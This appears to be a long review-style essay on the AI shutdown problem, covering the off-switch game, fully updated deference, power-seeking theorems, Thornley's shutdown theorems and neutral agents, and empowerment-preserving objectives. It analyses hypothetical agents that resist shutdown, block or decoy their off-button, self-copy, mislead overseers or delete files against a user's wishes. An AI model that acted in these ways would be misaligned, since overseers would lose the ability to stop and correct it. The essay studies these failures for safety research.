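A person's answers can mislead a machine if the machine mishears them, or if the person lies or is self-deceived. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reply that a person has no reason to lie to an assistant whose only aim is to satisfy that person's preferences. This addresses strategic lies by a single user, but not self-deception or mishearing. Designers also can't easily make a machine ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth notes that such a machine would do badly at tasks that require an accurate picture of human psychology, such as playing the board game Diplomacy.

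A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic when the stakes are high, because people are less likely to miss a disaster than a minor inconvenience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a human who lets the robot act with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where β (beta) measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27 percent of the time, but wrongly stops one worth 50 less than 1 percent of the time.

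Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a simple rule for this case. If the robot's belief about *U* is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferral is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With β at 10, a robot that expects its action to be worth 10 should defer if the standard deviation of its belief is at least about 14. Greater uncertainty makes large losses more likely, which the human will usually prevent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and this particular kind of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics of the situation.

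A machine may also ask and then ignore the answer. At an error rate of 2 percent, if Alice rejects the hotel, there is still about a 16 percent chance that she would like it. Because she would gain much more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, booking against her wishes is worth about 2.8 on average. An assistant free to choose after hearing her answer would therefore book the hotel regardless of what she said.

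The calculation leaves out any harm from the disobedience itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying an order and resisting it, even if everything that follows is the same. If defying Alice harms her by more than 2.8, in addition to any harm from the hotel, the assistant should accept her rejection. But this doesn't give it a reason to ask her first, because an assistant that expects to obey her gets 39.7 by asking and 40 by booking before she can object.

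The presence of other machines can also discourage deferral. Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems have each detected a threat to undersea cables. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off. But if each expects the other to act, both should act, since 3 is more than 2. In this example, a system should wait only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait too. Testing each system alone would not reveal this problem.

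### Agents that avoid information

The exceptions to Good's theorem also apply here. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or doubts its own updating, may refuse free information about what people want. Neth adds that a machine may also do so if it uses a range of probabilities because the evidence doesn't support an exact figure.

These exceptions matter less if the overseer never errs and its decision takes effect automatically. Deferral then yields the larger of *U* and 0 in every situation, so even an agent that is risk-averse or has no exact probabilities can't do better by acting or by switching itself off. The agent also doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly, because it doesn't make the final choice. Neth accepts that the objection depends on how one reads the game. If the machine hears the answer and then chooses for itself, it may refuse to ask because it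 distrusts its own learning, while if the answer takes effect automatically, it may refuse because the answer could be misleading.

A fallible overseer can therefore still put off a risk-averse agent. Suppose that an agent values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and then adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. For deleting the archive at once, this gives

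−30 + 0.8² × 40 = −4.4,

so the agent would rather leave it alone. If the owner's answer is free but wrong 30 percent of the time, deferral has a 6 percent chance of losing needed files and a 56 percent chance of a good deletion. The agent values it at

−30 + 0.94² × 30 + 0.56² × 10 ≈ −0.4.

The machine therefore does not ask. An expected-value maximiser would, because deferral is worth 3.8 to it and deletion only 2. Here, avoiding information makes the machine less useful but not more dangerous, because it then does nothing.

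Exact updating is often impractical, so Benavoli and colleagues tested whether approximations are good enough. In 1,000 simulations, they gave a robot 30 noisy choices made by a simulated human and used four methods to work out what the robot should do next. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences. It deferred in some cases under the three methods that represented its uncertainty, and these gave similar results even though some were much cruder than others. This suggests that designers don't need perfect updating to get some deferral, but deferral still isn't guaranteed, because any chance of faulty updating makes refusing information the better choice in some situation.

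### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters for the decision. In practice, the machine may have read a file she hasn't seen or run a test she doesn't know about. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a machine may then have a reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational human with the same goals.

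In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to write code that deletes some files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant is equally likely to write legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has written. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table gives the value of running it.

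| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the user approves. Always asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average and can do little damage on the wrong version. Modern code can crash the computer, but the user will approve it only on version 2.0, so it is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The average of the two is 1.75, the most the assistant and user can achieve together. When the assistant asks for approval, the user can also infer that the code is modern.

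The obvious remedy is for the assistant to say what kind of code it has written. If it always says this and then asks, the user will run the code only when it is worth 3 or 5, and the expected value rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can report everything it has observed never loses by deferring. But if it can send only short messages, letting it say more can make it defer less.

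Giving the human more information can have the same effect. A second example has three equally likely versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. The user then approves only on version 2.0, and the expected value is 1. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. The user then approves type B on versions 1.1 and 2.0, which raises the expected value to about 1.33. The better-informed user gets a better result but is asked about fewer programs.

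If the payoffs include everything that people care about, there is nothing wrong with this. The machine skips the question because acting without asking serves the user better, much as a good employee doesn't ask permission for everything. But Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people value. Losing oversight may then do harm that the calculation doesn't include.

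### A wrong model of what people want

An agent can fail to defer because its model leaves out the reason for deferring. Suppose the agent predicts whether anyone needs an archive only from the archive's age and how often people open it. The company must keep this archive for a tax inspection, but the model doesn't account for that, so the agent is certain that nobody needs it. It values deletion at 10 and deferral to an owner with error rate *e* at 10 × (1 − *e*). Any chance of error then makes it delete the files without asking. If the owner were asked and refused permission, the agent would conclude that the owner had made a mistake.

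Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases of this kind. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a human's goals from the human's behaviour. Carey showed that if the programmers misdescribe the possible reward functions, the machine can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The command still carries information about what people want, but the machine can't use it properly.

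Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that designers can reduce this danger by giving the machine a more complicated model than it seems to need. In their analysis, a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something people care about. Including irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient, and it still does better for the human than one that obeys every order. The archive agent should therefore consider many possible reasons for keeping files, even if most turn out not to matter.

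They also propose a way to detect that a robot's model is incomplete. A robot that estimates preferences with a standard method should nearly always obey the first order it receives. If its model implies that it should disobey that order, the model probably lacks something important, and the robot should become more obedient. The archive agent could likewise treat the owner's first refusal as a sign that its model is wrong. This helps only if the missing feature affects the early orders.

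The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a machine should ever override a mistaken shutdown command. Milli and colleagues argue that this is a feature, while Carey argues that it is a bug. A robot that can tell when its user has made a mistake will do better than one that follows every order literally. But a robot with a wrong model will see mistakes where there are none, and its users may then be unable to stop it. Carey therefore recommends looking for designs that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. Such a design might require that programmers have correctly built one small, verified part of the system, whereas a value-learning machine needs a correct account of all the goals people might have.

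*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever an attentive human would want it to. Among other things, the human must never request an unneeded shutdown, and the agent must know everything the human has observed. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent might still shut down when they aren't met. But they are hard to check in a real system, and the condition on the agent's knowledge fails when the human sees a danger that the machine has missed.

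### After the machine has learned what it can

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only by letting the human decide. A real machine may have other ways to find out what people want. The archive agent, for example, might read the company's email to see whether anybody needs the files. If searching has no drawbacks and always gives the right answer, searching before deciding whether to delete is worth 8, the same as deferring to an owner who is never wrong. If the owner is sometimes wrong, searching is better than deferring, and the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes.

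*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, turns this into a general objection. In its example, a machine considers three goals equally likely to be right. The machine starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers moving towards the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be the second or third.

Suppose a machine is unsure which of two equally likely goals is right. It would achieve 100 by pursuing the right goal and nothing by pursuing the wrong one, so guessing has an expected value of 50, as does dividing its effort equally between them. If it lets the humans switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves, less effectively, and achieve 60. Shutdown is the best of these choices. But the machine could also stay on, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 100. This is better than accepting shutdown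 as long as less than 40 is lost by staying on to learn.

A machine can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it will average over its remaining uncertainty and act on the result. If the archive agent could never find out whether anybody needs the files, it would value deletion at 2 and delete them. It would be as uncertain as before, but its quasi-option value would be zero. Arbital adds that a machine has a reason to resist being shut down now if it expects eventually to know enough to act without human help.

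This behaviour is harmless if the machine ends up with the right goal, but dangerous if its method of learning leads it to the wrong one. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour gives it a reason to consult people, but that reason disappears once it learns that they like red, and no answer they give will make it reconsider the paperclips.

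The post prompted an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers had raised the objection. Russell replied that the paperclip machine is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. A well-designed machine would start with a broad range of possible goals. Even if it settled on a slightly wrong goal, people might still get 99.9 percent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve without the machine.

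Russell also argued that staying on to learn is an action that people may want to stop. A machine gathering information might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless it is certain that observing is harmless, or already knows what the human will decide, it has the same reason to let the human choose as it has with any other action.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, not when it reaches certainty. He expects that by then, any learning rule people currently know how to write down would have led it far from human values. A rule that led to the right values would remove the need to stop the machine, but people still wouldn't be able to stop it.

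According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The off-switch theorem can't settle this, because it assumes that the true value of *U* is among those the robot considers possible and that the human's decision reveals whether it is positive. The objection does show that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only while the overseer knows something useful that the machine can't learn more easily in another way. That may be true for a long time, but designers can't rely on it to last.

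Arbital suggests looking for a machine that expects its reasoning about its goals to go wrong even after accounting for that expectation. Such a machine would see shutdown as its best option, but nobody yet knows how to build one. Other designs don't rely on uncertainty about goals. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an AI learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. These agents would have no reason to resist shutdown, however much they had learned.

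### People who cannot rank their options

In the original game, the human has a single scale of value. A real person may care about several things and have no fixed way to weigh them. An archive's owner might want both to save money and to preserve the company's history. If deletion is better for one aim and worse for the other, the owner may be unable to say which choice is better overall. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

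Benavoli and colleagues first prove the off-switch result again in a model where the machine learns a single scale of value from examples of the human's choices. The human has a plan, and the machine can replace it, leave it in place, or defer. The table shows their results for deferral when communication is free.

| | Machine certain of the human's utility | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human always chooses correctly | As good as the best alternative | Always best |
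| Human sometimes errs | Never best | Depends on the numbers |

The result for an uncertain machine and a human who never errs follows from Jensen's inequality, as do the earlier results on quasi-option value. If asking reduces utility at all, a machine that is certain never defers, even to a human who never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to remain in control should not penalise a machine for asking questions.

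They then consider what happens if researchers force people to choose between options they can't rank. This is common in AI training, where a person often sees two answers and has to pick the better one. The owner of the archive might choose deletion one day and preservation the next, with different aims in mind. A machine that assumes a single scale of value will treat these choices as inconsistent and the owner as someone who makes mistakes. If the machine also keeps only a single best estimate of the owner's preferences, it will never defer.

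The remedy is to let people decline to rank the options, and to let the machine learn several scales of value at once. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferral to a rational human is then never dominated, whether or not the machine is uncertain. (An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one.)

This is a weaker guarantee of deferral than the original theorem gives. Suppose that deleting the archive scores 5 for money and −3 for history, while keeping it scores 0 for both. If the machine defers, the owner will keep the archive, since deletion is not clearly better. But deferral doesn't dominate immediate deletion, because deletion saves more money. The theory therefore allows the machine either to defer or to delete the files. The archive is protected only because Benavoli and colleagues also assume that a machine takes no action when it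 can't rank its options.

They use a different argument for direct shutdown orders. They ask for a machine that never blocks a shutdown someone has ordered, never causes one that nobody ordered, and otherwise judges its tasks independently of the off switch. They prove that this is possible only if the value the machine gives to being on or off depends on the order it has received. A machine could fail to learn this dependence from examples that don't record what the human ordered. If people in the examples usually wanted the machine to stay on, it would learn to prefer staying on and try to block a shutdown.

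Obeying must also be worth more than anything the machine could gain by disobeying. If obedience is worth 100 and each task is worth at most 30, three tasks can't justify resisting a shutdown, but four could. No finite bonus can outweigh an unlimited number of tasks, so Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown order absolute priority. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because no number of smaller gains can add up to the larger one. A machine with these preferences obeys even if it thinks the human is wrong and has nothing left to learn, so fully updated deference is no longer a problem. But its obedience no longer comes from the value of information, and Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a priority into a real system.

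## Whose options does a shutdown preserve?

The robot in the off-switch game loses nothing when the human rightly stops it, because its only goal is to satisfy her preferences. When an agent has a goal of its own, a shutdown still leaves the overseer free to restart, retrain or replace it, but ends the agent's own chances to act. For such an agent, shutdown is the irreversible step, so option value is a reason to avoid it.

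Suppose an agent can reach nine futures if it keeps running and only one if someone stops it. Its goal assigns each future a value. Nobody else knows that goal, so an outside observer can model the ten values as independent random draws, uniform between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent that keeps running and picks its favourite of the nine futures can expect 0.9, while a stopped agent can expect 0.5. Each of the ten futures is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the agent does best by being stopped is only one in ten.

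The difference of 0.4 comes from knowing what each future is worth before choosing. An agent that had to pick one of the nine futures blindly would expect 0.5, the same as from stopping. If the agent doesn't yet know what the futures are worth but will learn this before it has to choose, the 0.4 is a quasi-option value.

The same calculation can favour stopping when the overseer makes it. If a shutdown leaves the overseer with nine futures to choose from, and letting the agent finish leaves only one, the expected value for the overseer is 0.9 from stopping and 0.5 from carrying on. The agent's and the overseer's calculations can both be correct, because they rank the futures by different goals.

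### Theorems about power-seeking

Turner and colleagues proved a theorem based on this kind of counting in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, with a finite number of fully observable states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would collect more reward.

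The result doesn't depend on rewards being independent, evenly spread draws. If staying on gives the agent more places to end up than shutting down does, then for any reward function, most ways of shuffling its rewards among the states make it optimal to stay on. For example, with ten possible end states and ten different rewards, the highest reward falls on the shutdown state in one shuffle out of ten. The result about shutdown applies to agents that give distant rewards about as much weight as immediate ones.

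The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't explain how an agent comes to have one goal instead of another. It also assumes perfect optimisation, which no trained system achieves. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped that assumption and required only that someone could redirect the agent's decision-making towards many different outcomes by changing its settings.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to bring training into the argument. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume that the agent has learned some reward function that leads to the best behaviour in every state it visited in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut itself down or move to other new states.

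If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, exchanging the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep returning to produces a new function that fits the training equally well. A sufficiently patient agent that learned the new function would not shut down. Each additional state of this kind allows another exchange, so with nine of them, and no ties between rewards, at most one function in ten makes shutdown the best choice.

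*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. In its example, a person finds somebody's unattended pet albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but having these options hardly makes a decent person less likely to walk away. Trained AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent with enough experience of shutdown requests may recognise a new one.

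In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered ideally rational agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. But he concluded that such biases give at best weak support to predictions that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

The one-in-ten figure is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal. Developers know more because they choose the training, but how much more depends on how well what the agent learns in training carries over to new situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that it could carry over badly if training includes few shutdown requests, but the theorems give no evidence either way.

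### Three theorems about shutdown buttons

Elliott Thornley took a route that doesn't depend on counting goals. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent with a shutdown button that works whenever someone presses it. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. His first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and that an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. The agent has to meet six conditions:

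- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind moving probability between prospects to which it is indifferent.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

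The theorem also assumes that manipulating the button takes nothing away from the agent's other work.

This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are complete. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option makes it prefer that option. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find zero to five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30.

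The third theorem allows interference to use up resources. Suppose a person will press the button after the first step unless the agent spends that whole step stopping them. If the agent leaves the button alone, it discovers 50 facts and then shuts down. If it interferes, it discovers nothing in the first step and 101 facts in the second. An agent that prefers 101 facts later to 50 now will interfere, provided an idle step before a shutdown makes no difference to it.

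How much an agent will give up to control the shutdown button depends on its patience. A perfectly patient agent would sacrifice 100 facts now to secure 101 later. An agent that wanted at least ten later facts for every fact now would sacrifice only 10 for the same 101. This impatient agent is easier to shut down, but it would also turn down a project whose later benefits were nine times what it gave up now. Thornley concludes that designers face a trade-off, because patience makes agents more useful but also more willing to make sacrifices to control the button.

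### When somebody asks the agent to stop

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it than not, but the same dog may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to.

A shutdown request can also change what an agent believes. Suppose an agent expects to gain 51 if it continues without causing a disaster, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will cause one and lose 1,000. Continuing is worth 0.99 × 51 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about 40. If an urgent request to stop raises that chance to 10 percent, continuing is worth about −54 and the agent should shut down, even if it has no special dislike of manipulating its shutdown button. This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it works only if the agent's own goal counts the disaster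 as a loss. An agent that cared only about discovering facts would learn from the request that people were worried, but would still expect to discover more by continuing.

The disagreement is therefore about whether training will give agents enough concern for what people want. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure of this. If developers penalise an agent for physically blocking the shutdown button, it may learn to avoid only that. It could still make a decoy button, persuade people with misleading arguments or create copies of itself that don't respond to the button. Even a general aversion to resisting shutdown might be too weak when the agent finds an opportunity much larger than any in its training.

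*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Anyone who uses Thornley's theorems to predict catastrophe would have to show that agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or be largely indifferent to them. This objection doesn't affect Thornley's more modest use of the theorems. Designers can be certain that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if they are certain that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions, and he uses the list of conditions as a guide to which one it should violate.

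### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Thornley proposes to break the completeness condition. Someone might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone exactly indifferent between pistachio and plain mint would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

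Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, recommends training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the agent's whole run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Between trajectories of different lengths, the agent has no preference, even if one of them is improved, and it chooses at random. To train this, developers would give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, in an environment where it can't see or remember its earlier choices.

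His main example is an unaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down after one step. Resisting takes effort that would have made one paperclip, but it makes the agent much more likely to get a second step.

| | Paperclips if the run lasts one step | Paperclips if it lasts two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
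| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run is short, and 3 instead of 2 if it is long, so the agent allows it. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up paperclips to shift probability from one run length to another.

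Thornley argues that an agent can choose at random between lengths without choosing at random whether to resist shutdown. On his account, a competent agent never treats any length as impossible. Both actions in the table give some chance of each length, so the agent can compare the actions length by length and reach a firm decision.

Neutrality doesn't rank two actions when one is better for short runs and the other for long ones, so Thornley adds a stronger rule. The agent adds up an action's expected utility for each possible run length, without weighting by how likely each length is. Suppose a run can last one or two steps, and one action earns the user $1 immediately while another earns $3 in the second step. The first is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the second is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests by choosing the second.

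This rule removes the agent's option-value reason to resist shutdown. In the paperclip example, resisting helps only by making a longer run more likely, and the agent ignores that change. It also ignores changes that make a shorter run more likely, so a neutral agent won't give anything up to bring about its own shutdown, even if that would preserve valuable options for its overseer.

But it can still value other options. Suppose the archive agent might be shut down tonight, before the owner answers, and that nobody would then follow up. Deleting the archive now is worth 2 either way. Waiting is worth 0 if the agent is shut down and 7.2 if it isn't. An ordinary maximiser would delete the files now if it thought its chance of staying on overnight was below 28 percent. The neutral agent compares 2 + 2 with 0 + 7.2, so it waits whatever that chance is.

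Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also waste effort. If the agent in the investment example were 99 percent likely to shut down before the second step, investing would earn 3 cents on average instead of $1. The agent would still invest, unless its designers had given less weight to longer runs.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls such losses a safety tax. It discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids where moving onto a certain square lengthened the run. The agents learned to be almost perfectly neutral about the run's length and, for any given length, collected nearly as many coins as possible. But a neutral agent in such a grid would take the longer run only about half the time, even if two more steps would bring it far more coins.

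The paper compares this to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not the authorities jail you, you would be richer if you hadn't paid. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay for protection against a smashed windscreen. He replies that the reasoning fails there because the driver prefers an intact windscreen to the money. Thornley's agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Its users may still lose something, because they may well want the longer run.

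The protection also depends on the agent having to give up something to resist. Thornley imagines the paperclip agent building a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button, so it blocks the button without giving up any paperclips. He suggests installing several buttons so that the agent is unlikely to cover them all by accident. An agent might also treat a successful escape as evidence that it is powerful and will make many paperclips, which could make resisting look better for long runs. Thornley expects this to matter little in practice, partly because escaping with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into trying.

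### An agent that tries to keep people's options open

Thornley's agent ignores the value of its own future options. The opposite approach is to make people's options the agent's goal, as Heitzig and Potham do in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026). Their agent considers everything a person might want and tries to keep as much of it as possible within reach, without trying to find out what anyone actually wants.

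The calculation starts with one person and one possible goal, which is a set of states of the world that the person might like to bring about. The agent estimates the probability that the person would attain the goal if they had it, allowing for human error and for what other people, and the agent itself, are likely to do. It reduces this figure for each step of delay. Call the result *C*. The person's power, measured in bits, is then

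*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ (zeta) to 2. Someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. With two certain outcomes to choose from, they have 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, so that each outcome has a 50 percent chance whatever they do, they have log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. A value of ζ above 1 favours options that people can rely on.

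The agent combines everyone's power into a single figure:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum now runs over people. A higher ξ (xi) gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit each, no increase in the power of three of them can make up for reducing the fourth to zero. The agent then combines *P* over future steps, discounting later ones and disliking both unevenness and uncertainty. It usually chooses the actions with the best long-term totals, but not always, because the measure may have left something out.

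This goal can make an agent hesitate before an irreversible action. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the agent to do either A or B, and neither can be undone. The person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of attaining the goal by 1 percent. If the agent obeys the first order, the person's *C* for each goal is 0.891. It rises to 0.964 if the agent asks for one confirmation and falls slightly to 0.958 if it asks for two, so the agent should ask once. It shouldn't keep asking indefinitely, because the person can't attain either goal if their orders never take effect.

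### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also examined whether such an agent would let people stop it. In their model, the agent helps one person and can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Enabling a button gives the person another option, which adds 1 bit of power. But the person loses the agent's help while it is paused, or permanently if it is destroyed.

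Suppose the person can attain eight goals with the agent's help and two without it. Each working button doubles the number of attainable goals, because the person can combine every goal with a choice about that button.

| | Agent running | Agent paused | Agent destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buttons | 8 | – | – |
| Pause button only | 16 | 4 | – |
| Both buttons | 32 | 8 | 2 |

When the settings for inequality between people and over time are both 1, the definitions imply that the agent tries to minimise the sum over future steps of 1 divided by the number of attainable goals. Without buttons, this fraction is 1/8 at every step. If the agent enables the pause button and expects to spend a share *p* of its time paused, the average is (1 − *p*)/16 + *p*/4. The agent therefore allows pauses if it expects people to use them less than a third of the time, because the average is then below 1/8.

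The agent is much less willing to enable the destroy button, because a single press permanently ends its help. If it discounts the future by 1 percent per step and expects to be paused 10 percent of the time, it will enable the destroy button only if the chance of a press is below about one in a thousand per step.

Heitzig and Potham reach the same general conclusion. For most combinations of settings, the agent disables the destroy button and enables the pause button, unless it expects too many pauses or its help makes too large a difference. For example, they report that an agent that raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100 will enable the pause button if the probability of a pause is below about 1 in 11. But their proof doesn't match their definitions. With both settings at 1, the proof uses −1/*y* as the value of a state with *y* bits of power, while the definitions give −2^(−*y*).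 With the correct formula, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. An agent that helps people a great deal would therefore be far less willing to accept a pause than they report.

The agent's reason for allowing pauses also differs from the robot's in the off-switch game, where the robot infers from a press that its plan was probably bad. This agent treats a press as an event with a known probability and learns nothing from it about its own mistakes. It enables the button because people might like to have one, and takes it away from those who seem most likely to use it.

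An agent can also make its shutdown more harmful by becoming more useful. *Human Control* describes how an agent might obey every shutdown order and still avoid shutdown, by making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to give the order. The paper proposes a requirement called caution, under which people must always be able to shut the agent down without their welfare falling, on average, below a neutral level. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that, at every step, it has a small chance of breaking down or turning against people. It would then have a reason not to let people depend on it too much.

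### Options and choices

Keeping someone's options open can conflict with doing what they ask, most obviously when they want to give up an option. Suppose a person orders an agent to permanently erase some private records. Before the agent obeys, the person can still attain two goals, keeping the records or erasing them, which is worth almost 1 bit. Afterwards the person can attain only one, which is worth 0 bits. If the agent expects to obey tomorrow, it can preserve the person's power for another day by waiting, and it will have the same reason to wait tomorrow.

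Heitzig and Potham's solution is for the agent to commit in advance to following certain orders. People can plan better when they know how the agent will respond, so an agent that tries to increase their power will make such commitments if it can. In their example with A and B, the agent obeys because it has already committed to obeying after a fixed number of confirmations. The conflict therefore becomes serious when an agent can't make a binding promise, or when an order falls outside the promises it has made.

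The measure can also favour a longer menu of options even when it makes people less likely to pick the one they want. Heitzig and Potham show that their agent won't offer an unlimited menu, because people make more mistakes when there is more to choose from. But the best menu by this measure can still be long. If a person picks what they want 95 percent of the time from two items, the best menu under their formula has about 18 items. The same person would pick what they wanted from that menu only about 53 percent of the time, and many people would prefer the two-item menu.

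The agent may even refuse to give people the means to harm themselves if it thinks they will probably use them. It may also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make it harder for them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these possibilities but are unsure whether they are undesirable, since the agent would do such things only when they increased people's total power. This defence assumes that their measure of power includes everything that matters about it, but a person the agent has deceived may reasonably feel they have lost some power.

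They also suggest a compromise in which the agent learns what people want and gives more weight to their more likely goals. In the private records example, let *w* be the agent's confidence that the person really wants to erase the records, and suppose that a day's delay takes 1 percent off the value of doing so. Erasing them now scores *w*. Waiting a day scores 0.99² × *w* + (1 − *w*), because the records still exist in the meantime. The agent erases them at once only if it is more than about 98 percent confident. A lower threshold would make the agent quicker to obey, but also more likely to destroy something because of an order given by mistake.

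## Can the cost of irreversibility be written into an agent's objective?

Heitzig and Potham's agent keeps people's options open because its designers made that its goal. Most agents have narrower goals, such as freeing storage space, and it is less clear that they will take enough care with irreversible steps. Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that ordinary expected-value optimisation gives too little weight to quasi-option value because it "treats the decision as a one-shot calculation". On this view, an optimiser has a built-in bias towards committing too early.

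### Does maximising expected value neglect irreversibility?

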